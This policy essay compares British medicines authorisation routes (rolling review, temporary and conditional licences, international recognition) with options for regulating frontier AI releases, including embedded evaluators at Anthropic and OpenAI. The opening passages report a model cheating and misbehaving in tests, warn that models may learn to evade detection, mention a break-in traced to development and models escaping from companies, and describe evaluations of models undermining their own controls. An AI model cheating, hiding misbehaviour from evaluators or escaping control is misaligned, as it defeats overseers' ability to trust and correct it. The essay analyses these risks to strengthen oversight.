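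METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and other misbehaviour. But it warned that a future model might seem to behave better only because it had learned to avoid detection. To rule that out, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which they do not get in ordinary testing before release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to offer evaluations during development, so it stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

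A regulator would spend some time reviewing models that their developers later abandoned. Reviewing these models is less wasteful than reviewing a drug that fails its trial, because a model can do damage inside the company, or escape from it, before the developer abandons it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest practice in AI to rolling review began in the second half of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary agreements to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

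Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team has company equipment and workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

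Anthropic's earlier terms gave METR less freedom. In their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether, although it redacted nothing.

On 5 November, METR published two reports based on its deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Readers have to take much of this conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October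 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions, which Anthropic made on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that evaluators on site can still disagree with their hosts. The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

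OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations:

- Apollo Research is placing six people there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, tests and internal use.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. It will be able to test checkpoints from the run.
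- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on any request for more access. It can also ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models an early review would cover. Transluce can report what access it asked for and was refused, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

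Apollo faces a different restriction, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started the pilots voluntarily, but thought they fell short of the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

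In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

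Evaluators in these arrangements have influence mainly through publicity, so redactions matter a great deal. MHRA assessors regularly read trade secrets and can reject a drug without revealing them. An AI regulator with a similar power could act on evidence the public never saw. It would also need the right to choose what it examined, because a company that sets the scope of a review can steer it away from problems without redacting anything.

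### When assessors get too close

The MHRA offers advice during a rolling review partly to "reduce the risk of failure at the final phase". But the more an assessor has helped a company improve its evidence, the more reluctant they may be to conclude that the drug is still not good enough.

The American approval of aducanumab, an earlier Alzheimer's drug from Eisai's partner Biogen, shows what can go wrong. In March 2019 Biogen stopped its two main trials because they seemed to be failing. It later concluded from additional data that one of them had worked. FDA staff worked with Biogen on the new analysis, and together they wrote a briefing document for the agency's outside advisers.

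None of the 11 advisers voted to accept that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, but the FDA approved the drug in June 2021. A congressional investigation reported at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in one year, and criticised the FDA for not recording all its contacts. The FDA's own review found the contacts appropriate. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

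Britain's safeguards mostly work by keeping the people involved independent of one another. The CHM advises independently of the MHRA's staff, and its members may not have personal financial interests in drug companies. Civil service rules can restrict the jobs officials take after they leave. The MHRA publishes an assessment report when it authorises a medicine, so outsiders can check its reasoning. Most importantly, a company cannot choose its assessors, and it cannot get a licence if it stops them from doing their work.

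These protections have limits. The MHRA depends heavily on company fees, and in 2005 the Commons Health Committee worried that competing for this income could distract the agency from public health. Rolling review also weakens the separation between advisers and assessors. The MHRA may consult the same experts about each part of an application, and one group advised on the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine five times in under three months. By the last round, its members were reviewing a vaccine whose requirements they had been helping to shape since September.

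The AI evaluators have fewer protections. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

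Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees, METR works from a building that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. METR had already disclosed the first two facts itself. It also disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold, which suggests that such ties do not determine its conclusions. The criticism that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority is harder to answer.

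Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners who work inside large American banks. Those examiners have legal powers, so a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their conclusions, but even these powers did not always keep them independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed. People he interviewed described on-site colleagues who deferred to the banks, and one said the deference had set in within three weeks.

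An AI regulator could reduce the danger by giving the final decision to people who took no part in the early review, with a written record of everything the first team had told the developer. It could also rotate its staff between companies and bar them from joining one they had recently assessed. But a second team would need time to learn about the model, which would use up some of the time saved by starting early. There may also be too few people to do this, since many who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or might want to.

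## Temporary and conditional authorisation

On 2 December 2020, after a rolling review, the MHRA cleared the health department to supply the Pfizer/BioNTech Covid vaccine temporarily, on conditions that the agency could change as it learned more. People often call this Britain's first Covid vaccine licence, but the vaccine was still unlicensed six days later, when Margaret Keenan, a 90-year-old in Coventry, received the first dose outside a trial.

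Medicines law also has a licence for promising drugs whose trials are unfinished. Like the emergency route, it lets patients have a medicine early, but it imposes different duties and ends differently. Either route could be a model for releasing an AI system to a limited group before anyone is confident enough to release it to everybody.

### Permission to supply an unlicensed vaccine

Regulation 174 lets the licensing authority temporarily authorise the supply of unauthorised medicines in response to a suspected or confirmed spread of pathogens, toxins, chemical agents or nuclear radiation, so a company with a promising cancer drug cannot use it. The regulation sets no standard of evidence, so officials have to judge how much uncertainty the emergency justifies.

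The health department, not Pfizer, asked for the authorisation on 17 November 2020, a day before the final trial result. The CHM recommended supplying the vaccine to people aged 16 and over if the company met the MHRA's conditions. According to the MHRA, the experts took account of the urgent risk to life and the lack of other Covid vaccines.

Lord Bethell, a junior health minister, replied to two officials in his department on 1 December, approving the supply until the vaccine obtained a marketing authorisation (Bethell, 2020). He added that there was "no general authorisation to place this vaccine on the market", so Pfizer could not start selling it to private clinics. The department had also asked whether people who had already had Covid needed special precautions, and he confirmed that the CHM had suggested none.

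A health minister was deciding on a request from his own department while the whole government wanted a vaccine. The law allows this because health ministers are the licensing authority. The decision was credible largely because the CHM had given independent advice and the MHRA published its assessment. An emergency route for AI would need similar safeguards, since ministers could be just as eager to see a particular model in use.

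### Conditions for everyone who handled the vaccine

Ministers added regulation 174A in October 2020, about six weeks before they needed it. It lets the licensing authority attach conditions to a temporary authorisation. Under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, if anyone breaches a condition, or supplies the medicine for a use the authority has not recommended, the authorisation no longer covers that supply and the ordinary ban applies again. For example, a warehouse that shipped the vaccine after letting it get too warm would have been supplying it illegally.

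The MHRA's *Conditions of Authorisation for COVID-19 Vaccine Pfizer/BioNTech (Regulation 174)* (2020) authorised one named batch, EJ0553, and required separate approval for each later batch. Pfizer and BioNTech had to monitor side effects as if they held a marketing authorisation, submit to inspections, and promptly report any new data that affected the balance of risk and benefit. The instructions for use also counted as conditions, which made the age limit legally binding.

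The storage rules were the most detailed. Distributors had to keep the vaccine at about −70°C until they moved it to an ordinary fridge, where at first it lasted only five days. Vaccinators had to use each vial within six hours of diluting it. These rules applied to wholesalers and NHS bodies as well as the manufacturer, because a mistake by any of them could have ruined the vaccine.

The conditions had one deliberate exception, which let a prescriber give the vaccine outside the instructions if the patient's welfare would otherwise be in jeopardy and the prescriber took direct responsibility. The reasoning is similar to that behind specials, the medicines that manufacturers make to order.

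The emergency rules also limit who can be sued. Regulation 345, *Immunity from civil liability*, protects manufacturers, health professionals and some others when they follow the authority's recommendation. In 2020 ministers extended this protection to distributors and to vaccinators who were not health professionals, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2020). Only a serious breach of the conditions removes the immunity, and people who had no part in the breach keep theirs, so a vaccinator would not be liable for a wholesaler's broken freezer. Manufacturers can still face claims under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 over defective products, according to Blake Morgan's *Loss of immunity*. A separate public scheme pays £120,000 to people severely disabled by certain vaccines.

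The government's three-week consultation on these changes drew 191,740 completed questionnaires, and many respondents raised concerns about unlicensed vaccines or the wider legal immunity.

### How the conditions changed

On the first day of vaccinations, two NHS workers with a history of serious allergies had severe reactions. The next day the MHRA told staff not to vaccinate anyone who had ever had a serious allergic reaction to a vaccine, medicine or food. By 30 December it had enough evidence to narrow the restriction to people allergic to the vaccine's ingredients. It also relaxed its advice on pregnancy and breastfeeding that day.

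The MHRA kept amending the conditions into the following autumn. One amendment extended the vaccine's life in an ordinary fridge from five days to 31, which made it much easier for small surgeries to use. On 4 June 2021 the agency lowered the minimum age to 12. It also required the companies to provide six months of safety data on the 12- to 15-year-olds in their trial, once available.

The government had expected temporary authorisations to be short and had suggested that a condition could set a time limit. But the MHRA gave this one no end date; it would last until the agency withdrew it or issued a full marketing authorisation. That was reasonable in a pandemic of unknown length, but it meant there was no date by which anyone had to justify continuing the arrangement.

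On 21 December 2020 the European Commission granted the vaccine a conditional marketing authorisation, which also covered Northern Ireland because EU medicines rules still applied there. The MHRA later relied on that decision to license the vaccine in Great Britain. In October 2022, after the companies had supplied more data, the Commission turned the conditional authorisation into an ordinary one.

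### Licences granted on incomplete evidence

Britain has run its own conditional authorisation scheme since January 2021, with the same criteria as the EU's. The drug must meet an unmet medical need, usually by treating a serious disease that has no satisfactory treatment or by being much better than existing treatments. The evidence so far must show that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the benefit to patients of having the drug now must outweigh the risk of approving it before those data arrive.

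The licence lasts for a year and comes with a list of studies that the company must finish by set dates. The company has to apply for each renewal, which gives the regulator a regular chance to check on the studies and reconsider the drug. Once the evidence is complete, the company can get an ordinary licence.

In November 2023 the MHRA gave conditional authorisation to Casgevy, the first authorised treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Doctors take a patient's blood stem cells, edit them in a laboratory and put them back, to treat sickle cell disease or a severe form of the blood disorder beta thalassaemia. In the sickle cell trial, 28 of the 29 patients followed for long enough to judge the result had gone at least a year without a severe pain crisis. That is a striking result, but 29 patients are too few to detect an uncommon side effect, and a year is too short to know how long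 the benefit lasts.

Some medicines will never have full evidence, for example because the disease is too rare or the necessary trial would be unethical. Under regulation 60 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, the licensing authority can grant a licence in "exceptional circumstances" if the applicant shows that it cannot provide comprehensive data. The authority must review the conditions on such a licence, and whether the company is meeting them, at least once a year.

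| | Temporary authorisation | Conditional marketing authorisation | Authorisation in exceptional circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for using it | A spreading biological, chemical or nuclear threat | An unmet medical need | Comprehensive data are unobtainable |
| Missing evidence | May follow later, as the conditions require | The company expects to supply it | The company may never be able to supply it |
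| Is it a marketing authorisation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How long it lasts | Until withdrawal or a full licence, in the vaccine's case | One year, renewable | Continues, with at least yearly review |

Much can remain unknown about a drug authorised in exceptional circumstances. The EU authorised tecovirimat, a smallpox drug, on this basis in 2022. Smallpox no longer exists outside two laboratories, and nobody could ethically infect volunteers with it. Researchers instead gave the drug to monkeys and rabbits infected with related viruses, and tested its safety in healthy people. The EU also authorised it for mpox, a milder relative of smallpox. In 2024 a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that it cleared patients' mpox sores no faster than a placebo. The drug may still work against smallpox, but the animal results were a poor guide to its effect on mpox.

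An AI regulator would often be unable to get full evidence either, because evaluators have to use harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous tasks. But if the law made an exception whenever full evidence was unobtainable, nearly every frontier developer could claim it. A better rule might require the developer to name each test that nobody can run, explain what the substitute could miss, and accept tighter limits on use as a result.

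### Whether companies finish the studies

Most of the evidence on conditional licences comes from the EU, which has granted them since 2006. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years, during which 30 were granted. Eleven had become ordinary licences, after an average of about four years, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The other 17 were still conditional. The agency judged that companies had met most of their obligations on time.

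A less favourable analysis by Rita Banzi and colleagues, covering European approvals up to 2013, found delays or discrepancies in more than a third of cases. The two findings are compatible, since "most" allows for many failures and a study can count as on time because the regulator agreed to a later date. The European record still looks better than the American example that Carpenter and Ezell cite, in which companies had fulfilled fewer than a third of their commitments after five years.

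Finishing a study on time is of little use unless the regulator acts on a bad result. The EU did act on one for olaratumab, a treatment for soft tissue cancers. In a trial of 133 patients, those who took it with chemotherapy typically lived for 26.5 months, against 14.7 months on chemotherapy alone. The EU granted a conditional licence in November 2016. A larger trial then found almost no difference, with patients typically living for 20.4 months with olaratumab and 19.7 months without it. The EU revoked the licence in July 2019, about six months after the company announced the result.

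Withdrawing ataluren took far longer. The EU conditionally authorised it in 2014 for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, although the main trial had missed its target. Two further trials also missed theirs. The European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against renewal in September 2023, but the company challenged this, and the European Commission asked the experts to reconsider. The licence ended in March 2025, more than ten years after it began. Families who believed the drug was slowing their sons' decline were understandably reluctant to lose it, and they had few alternatives.

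A yearly expiry date did not prevent this, because officials could find reasons to renew each time. Companies that had built their software around a conditionally cleared AI model would also lobby to keep it, though with a weaker moral claim than those families. To make expiry dates effective, a regulator would have to state before release which results would end the permission, and require users to have a fallback.

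Conditional medicines typically took four years to earn an ordinary licence, which would be far too long for AI. A frontier developer may retire a model within a year or two, and would then have little reason to finish studying it. But the developer would also want approval for its next model, perhaps within months. By refusing to consider that model until the overdue studies were complete, the regulator would have more leverage than a medicines regulator has over a company with a single drug.

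### "L-plates" for medical AI

In recommendations published on 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) used the rules for British learner drivers as a model for regulating some kinds of AI. Learner drivers must display a red letter L and drive under the supervision of a qualified driver. The commission, an independent advisory body that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, had gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people.

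According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants staged authorisation for "new AI models". They would start under close supervision and tight restrictions, and get fuller authorisation once they had proved safe and effective in practice. The proposal concerns AI used in healthcare, such as software that looks for strokes on brain scans, which the MHRA can regulate as a medical device. It would not require OpenAI to get permission before releasing a general-purpose chatbot.

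The Commission would also be selective about where these systems were first used. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the pathway could involve partnerships with healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI, with extra risk controls and a plan for gathering the evidence needed for full authorisation. For example, a hospital might have to show that it could monitor the software for mistakes and switch it off.

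Commissioners had discussed a related idea in March, when the chair stressed that it was not yet under active development. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) record agreement that somebody would first have to define a "ready" hospital and a "novel" system, and that large-scale early use would need better monitoring. Members also insisted that accrediting hospitals should not relieve manufacturers of their duty to show that a product is safe. Staged release does carry that risk, because a developer that can describe its first customers as a test may do less testing of its own.

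Supervision can also be weaker than it looks. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) warns that AI systems can undermine human judgement, leaving a person nominally responsible for a decision the software has in effect made. A doctor who has agreed with a scanner's software 500 times may not check the next scan carefully. A hospital could test its supervision by mixing in scans that the software is known to have misread and counting how many its doctors catch.

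On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). But its commitment to staged pathways is tentative. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) describes the government as "exploring" them, with a full timetable for the reforms due by spring 2027. Britain does not yet have a record of staged authorisation, even for medical AI, that a frontier regulator could learn from.

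### Releasing a frontier model in stages

Developers have sometimes staged releases voluntarily. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It published a small version at once and bigger ones in May and August, while looking for signs of misuse. In November it released the full model, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had trained and published a model of the same size.

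Each of those releases was permanent, because OpenAI published the weights. For a hosted model, a regulator could adapt much more of what the MHRA did in 2020. The first clearance might cover only named organisations, such as hospital trusts and water companies with their own security teams. The developer would check who was using each account and report stolen logins. Regulation 174A bound everyone in the vaccine's supply chain, and an AI version would need to bind the cloud companies and software firms that passed the model on.

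A limited release would produce useful evidence about accidents. If 1,000 approved users each sent 50 requests a day for 30 days, and none of the 1.5 million requests led to a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500,000 by the rule of three. A model handling a billion requests a day could then cause up to 2,000 serious accidents a day. The regulator might therefore want to expand access in several steps, each perhaps ten times larger than the last, instead of going straight from one trial to general release.

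That evidence would reveal very little about misuse, however large the group. The vetting is supposed to exclude the people most likely to attack a hospital, so their absence from the results would show only that the vetting worked. The regulator would still need skilled testers to attack the model's safeguards before opening it to the public. The MHRA had a milder version of this problem with children. Trials in adults could not establish whether the vaccine was safe for children, so the MHRA waited for more data before lowering the age limit.

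Limits on use would be harder to enforce than limits on users. A vaccinator can check a patient's age, but a request to find weaknesses in a computer network may look the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an attacker. The developer could require users to prove that they control a system before the model will examine it, much as website owners prove that they control a domain before they get a security certificate. This would work for people testing their own networks, but it would be less useful to researchers who have good reason to look for flaws in widely used software that belongs to someone else.

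The developer would also have to keep records of what the model did and send the regulator any information that changed the assessment of its risks, as Pfizer and BioNTech had to do for their vaccine. Logs of agents' actions would be more useful for this than users' complaints, because someone whose computer an agent has broken into may not know which model was responsible. But some of the first users would be handling patients' records or details of unrepaired security flaws, and would want limits on who could read the logs. A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be an obvious target for thieves.

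The equivalent of approving each vaccine batch might be approving each version of a model. Before letting approved users switch to an update, the regulator could check that the weights, filters and tools matched those it had assessed. This could take a day or two for a minor update. A developer that changed the model without asking would have no authorisation for the new version, just as a vaccine batch had none until the MHRA approved it.

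The permission should probably also expire unless the regulator renews it. Major releases are two or three months apart, so a 90-day limit would make more sense than the year allowed for medicines. The regulator would then have to decide again at about the time a better model arrived. Organisations that depend on the model for security would need notice before losing access, so the regulator could let them keep it for a short period while closing it to new users. The regulator would also need a separate power to cut off access at once if the model turned out to be dangerous.

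None of these limits would hold once a developer published a model's weights. A regulator could still require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, and use that time to see what people did with it. As with GPT-2, the wait would be less useful if somebody else published an equivalent model first.

### When urgency is a reason to wait

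By the time the MHRA finished its assessment, the UK had recorded more than 60,000 deaths from Covid. The virus would have kept killing people whatever the agency decided, and the vaccine was the best available way to stop it. The danger was therefore a reason to accept some uncertainty and supply the vaccine early.

A frontier model awaiting approval may itself be the source of the danger. If testers discover that a new model can break into hospital networks with little help, the priority is to keep it away from the public, and perhaps to restrict its use inside the company too. Responding to that emergency with a temporary authorisation would expose the public to the danger, because the developer could release the model while the assessment continued.

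The argument changes once attackers have an equivalent model, for instance one published abroad or built from stolen weights. Withholding the new model then gives defenders little protection and stops them from using it. Hospitals and power companies need to find their weaknesses before criminals do, so giving them rapid access becomes more like supplying the vaccine. There may also be a case for giving defenders access before attackers catch up, because repairs take time, but only if vetting and security are good enough to prevent a leak.

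A narrow version of regulation 174 could cover these cases. It might allow supply in response to the suspected or confirmed spread of a specified attack capability, as the medicines rule does for toxins and pathogens. The request could come from a public body such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which is responsible for defence and does not profit from the release. If developers could make the request, they would have an incentive to describe every launch as a defensive emergency. Someone outside that body should decide, on published expert advice, and the authorisation should have an end date, which the 2020 authorisation lacked.

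Early access would also help only if defenders made good use of it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The infected trusts were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. An AI model could give a hospital a longer list of flaws, but early access would be wasted if nobody had time to repair them. The government would have to pay for the repairs as well as approve the model, and anyone choosing a date for wider release would need to know how quickly hospitals were making them.

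## Relying on other countries' regulators

By the time a drug company applies for a British licence, regulators in the United States or the European Union have often read the same trial results. The MHRA can use their work to shorten its own, and usually does. Between 2021 and 2024 it approved 99 new active substances. *The Impact of Brexit on Pharmaceutical Regulation and Approval in the UK*, by Jallow, O'Neill and colleagues, found that the MHRA relied on an EU decision for 63% of them and on another foreign regulator's decision for a further 10%.

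Regulators distinguish recognition from reliance. Recognition means accepting another regulator's decision, while reliance means giving its assessment significant weight but still making your own decision (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025, *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*). Britain's procedure has "recognition" in its name, but the MHRA can still refuse a drug.

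### The International Recognition Procedure

Since 1 January 2024, a company has been able to use the MHRA's recognition procedure if one of the agency's "reference regulators" has already authorised its product. The MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* lists the regulators of the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland, along with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the national agencies of the European Economic Area.

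The product must have the same active and inactive ingredients, in the same amounts and form, as the one the foreign regulator approved, and it must come from the same group of companies or a licensee. For example, American approval of a tablet cannot support a British application for a syrup.

The foreign regulator must also have done a full assessment of its own. If Singapore had approved a drug by relying on the FDA, the company could not use Singapore's approval in Britain. Without this rule, five countries could approve a drug based on one review, and their approvals would seem to be independent. Emergency approvals don't count either, so a foreign equivalent of Britain's December 2020 vaccine decision would not qualify.

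The company gives the MHRA every version of the foreign regulator's assessment report, its own answers to that regulator's questions, and a list of differences between the two applications. The supplement to the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* requires the foreign assessment to be complete, in English and unredacted except for personal information. The company must obtain the assessment itself, because the foreign regulator has no duty to send the MHRA anything. It must also disclose whether another reference regulator has refused the product.

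There are two timetables:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum age of the foreign approval | 2 years | 5 years |
| Time limit | 60 days | 110 days |
| Clock-stop | None | One, at Day 70, normally up to 60 days |
| Typical product | Made the same way as abroad, with no complicating features | First of its kind, conditionally approved, or a cell or gene therapy |
| If major objections remain | May move to Route B | CHM advises, and the 210-day national timetable applies |

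The five-year limit replaced a ten-year one in July 2026, according to the Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult. Companies must now also give eight weeks' notice of an application for a new active substance, and they get only one chance to correct errors when the MHRA checks that an application is complete.

A drug has to take Route B if it works in a new way, if its main trial had no comparison group, or if it has newer trial results than the foreign regulator saw. This applies even if the FDA recently approved it. The MHRA can reject an application on either route if it finds the evidence is not robust enough, and it may take longer if foreign regulators have reached different conclusions.

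The US, EU and UK regulators reached different conclusions about the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, although all three had the results of the same trial. The FDA gave it full approval in July 2023. A year later the EMA's expert committee recommended refusing it, because it thought the small benefit did not outweigh the risks. The MHRA authorised it the following month, except for the patients at highest genetic risk. That November the EMA's committee changed its mind and recommended the drug with the same restriction. A country relying on another regulator would have allowed the drug for the patients at highest risk if it had copied the FDA, or denied it to everybody if it had copied the EMA's first opinion.

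### How much time it saves

The first approval under the procedure, for the bone drug Xgeva, took 30 days. It was granted on 29 February 2024 (Clinical Services Journal, *MHRA grants first approval via the new International Recognition Procedure*, 2024). The case was easy because, as Eglovitch (2024) explained in *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*, Xgeva had been licensed since 2011 and the company only wanted to sell it in a ready-filled syringe.

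Companies were slower to use this procedure for new drugs. In the first half of 2024 the MHRA relied on EU decisions for 15 of the 16 new active substances it authorised, but only one of those 15 came through the new procedure, according to Pink Sheet's *UK MHRA To Retain Multiple Approval Pathways From 2025*. Companies had applied for most of the others under an older scheme that covered only EU decisions.

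By 1 May 2025 the MHRA had decided 456 applications under the new procedure. In *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, Wang, Zhang and Uddin looked at the new active substances among them, 11 on Route A and 14 on Route B. Eleven of the Route B applications relied on the EMA, two on the FDA and one on Canada's regulator. Route B reviews took 184 days on average, which probably includes time companies spent answering questions. The three drugs that relied on North American approvals reached Britain before the EU approved them, while the other 11 reached the EU first.

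Decisions in 2026 have mostly been on time. The MHRA reports that from April to June, the median time was 57 days for Route A and 104 for Route B, compared with 162 for new active substances assessed nationally. By September, its reported medians had risen to 60 and 109 days, so assessors were using almost all the time they had.

Applications based on an EU approval tend to go faster than the rest. Pink Sheet's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* reports that the head of the procedure at the MHRA told companies to expect this because EU requirements are so similar to Britain's. In a survey by the generic manufacturers' trade body, reported by Pharmacy Business, 85% of applications based on an EU approval finished in under three months.

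Relying on a foreign regulator's assessment saves time only if the domestic regulator has staff free to review it. In January 2024, when the MHRA had a large backlog, decisions under the older EU schemes took an average of 195 days against a limit of 67, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA eliminates backlog of medicines awaiting marketing authorisation*. A regulator that relies on another's assessments also tends to approve drugs later than the other does. Jallow and colleagues put the average approval lag for new drugs at 7.9 months for the MHRA, 5.3 for the EMA and 1.6 for the FDA.

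### Assessing a drug together

Regulators can avoid this wait by working on an application at the same time. Britain does this with Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland through the Access Consortium. The company sends the same evidence to each participating regulator, and they divide it up, so that one might review manufacturing and another the clinical trials. They check each other's work and send the company a single list of questions. Each country then makes its own decision. The MHRA aims to make Britain's decision within 210 days of the start.

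Skerritt and colleagues report that the consortium had approved 60 new active substances this way by the end of 2023. Most of the time saved came before the assessment began. The gap between a company's first application elsewhere and its application to Australia was about a year shorter for these drugs than for others, while the Australian review was only 27 days shorter and the Canadian review only five days shorter. Companies choose which drugs to send through the consortium, which may explain some of the earlier applications. During the pandemic, the members decided that dividing up the work was too slow and shared information instead. The MHRA now chairs the group and wants more assessments that involve all five members.

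The FDA runs a similar scheme for cancer drugs, Project Orbis, which began in 2019 and includes Britain. When a company applies to several countries at about the same time, the partner regulators can attend the FDA's review meetings. In the most common version, the company applies to the partner country only after the FDA has approved the drug, so the partner receives the FDA's information but takes no part in its review. By September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 applications through Orbis, and 88 of those also had approval from at least one partner. In Switzerland, Orbis reviews were 120 days shorter than reviews of other cancer drugs, but in Australia they were 23 days longer.

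### What reliance depends on

Reliance works for medicines partly because companies can send nearly the same application everywhere. The MHRA's *eCTD guidance for marketing authorisation and post-authorisation applications* requires applicants to the recognition procedure to use the electronic Common Technical Document, the format that most large markets share. A UK assessor therefore knows where to find the toxicity studies in an application prepared for Canada.

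AI developers have no such format. They publish "system cards" describing how they tested their models, but each company chooses what to include. The closest equivalent is the safety report that developers send to the EU under its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

Regulators also need to agree on what counts as good evidence and whose judgment to trust. The World Health Organization (WHO) helps with trust by assessing regulators. *From benchmarking to global leadership* describes how the WHO's listing of Singapore's regulator gave other countries a basis for relying on its assessments and inspections. Nobody certifies AI testing bodies in this way. Their tests are also harder to compare, since two bodies may allow the same model different amounts of computation.

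Confidentiality makes reliance harder even between close allies. Companies can struggle to get unredacted reports from the FDA, and few Japanese reports exist in English. Skerritt and colleagues, whose paper was written partly by staff at the drug company Eli Lilly, say these problems are why the EMA has become regulators' main partner for reliance. So the FDA, which is usually first to approve a new drug, is less useful to other countries than it could be. The MHRA and the FDA announced a liaison programme in June 2026 to deepen their cooperation, according to the MHRA's *Board Meeting Held in Public* (2026). A report on a frontier AI model would be even more sensitive, because it might contain working instructions for an attack.

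Reliance depends above all on a foreign regulator that approves or rejects products and gives its reasons. This condition is the hardest to meet for frontier AI.

### Candidates for an AI reference regulator

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is AISI's closest counterpart. It tests models by agreement with developers and publishes some of the results, but it does not license models.

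The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be an awkward body for a British regulator to rely on. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and when the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, its new duties included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which might well include British pre-clearance. CAISI's measurements could still be sound, but Britain would have a reason to ask for the raw records.

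The two institutes have already done something like work-sharing. In 2024, before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they jointly tested the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. They published their findings about four weeks after the release, with no verdict on whether it should have gone ahead.

The EU's AI Office has much more legal power. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the safety reports from the code's signatories are the companies' own assessments.

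AISI and CAISI also belong to an international network of government testing bodies, whose members have run joint exercises since 2024, mainly to improve testing methods. These exercises have tested models in several languages and tested agents for fraud and leaks of private data. In 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It measures models and leaves decisions about them to others.

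China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. But the tests mostly cover political and other forbidden content, and the authorities do not publish the kind of reasoned assessment that the MHRA requires from a reference regulator.

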